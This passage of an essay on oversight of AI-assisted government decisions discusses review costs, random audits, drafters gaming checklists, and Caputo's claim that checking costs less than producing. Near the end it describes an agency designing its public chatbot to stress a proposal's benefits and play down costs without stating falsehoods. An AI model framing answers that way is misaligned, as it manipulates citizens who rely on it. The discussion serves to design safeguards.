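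A small agency that makes 12 such decisions a year would spend 480 hours on 40-hour reviews, a bit more than a quarter of one person's working time. That is a lot for a staff of five, but possible. A full dossier would be much harder, because few small agencies employ anyone who can test an AI system for bias or try to break it. Caputo would require less documentation for low-stakes systems and let a central body examine the most important ones. Small agencies could also share a tested tool, as long as they use it for the same task.

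Neither approach lets officials review every small decision. A benefits official with 3.4 hours per case can't spend a day on each file. The office could check 25 randomly chosen cases a year in full, at nine hours each, and use what it finds to correct the system or the instructions. An applicant whose case isn't among the 25 would still depend on an appeal.

Drafters who learn the checklist can work around it. If reviewers spend an hour on each decisive claim, a drafter with a weak number has a reason to label it as background. A drafter can also fill the list of contrary evidence with weak studies that are easy to reject, or choose sources because the software can find them. Reviewers can make this harder by testing some of the background figures and fully checking a few extra claims. Agencies should also vary the errors they plant. But a drafter who makes 20 small choices, each defensible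 and all favouring the same conclusion, may still pass all these tests. People who would lose from the decision are the most likely to object, which is a good reason to publish the claim table while they can still comment.

### Could AI make government easier to oversee?

Caputo argues that critics compare AI with an idealised version of the existing system. Courts and legislators already struggle to understand technical decisions, so they mostly check whether the agency followed the right steps. Human experts can't always say accurately why they reached a conclusion, and many learn to write reasons that will survive a lawsuit.

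AI could make these decisions easier to question. A congressional aide might ask which assumptions a rule's estimated benefits depend on and how changing them would affect the result. Someone who was denied a benefit could find out what evidence would help on appeal. Software could also examine every decision in a programme, whereas human auditors have time for only a few.

Caputo considers the objection that a dossier and an audit would only add procedure to a system that already has too much. He answers that checking something generally costs less than producing it, and that an agency can reuse one audit for many decisions, so the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the complexity of government. He calls this claim "falsifiable" and accepts that his proposal fails if audits become more expensive at the same rate as the systems they cover.

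The evidence so far is against his argument for cited facts, because tools such as Asta can produce citations hundreds of times faster than people can check them. Software can check whether cited sources exist, but it can't take over checking whether they support the decisive claims or searching for omissions. His argument is stronger for calculations. If the agency publishes its formulas, a family living beside the pipeline could ask a model to rerun the numbers and learn that the rule depends on a leak rate above 1.33. Until now they would have needed an economist to do that, though they would still have to find out the actual leak rate.

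The family should also be able to choose its own tool. Caputo warns that an agency could design its public chatbot to stress a proposal's benefits and play down its costs without making a false statement. He would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and have an independent body check samples of the answers. A simpler safeguard is to publish the claim table and the saved sources in a format any software can read, so that a company, a newspaper or a neighbour can question the same evidence with a different model.
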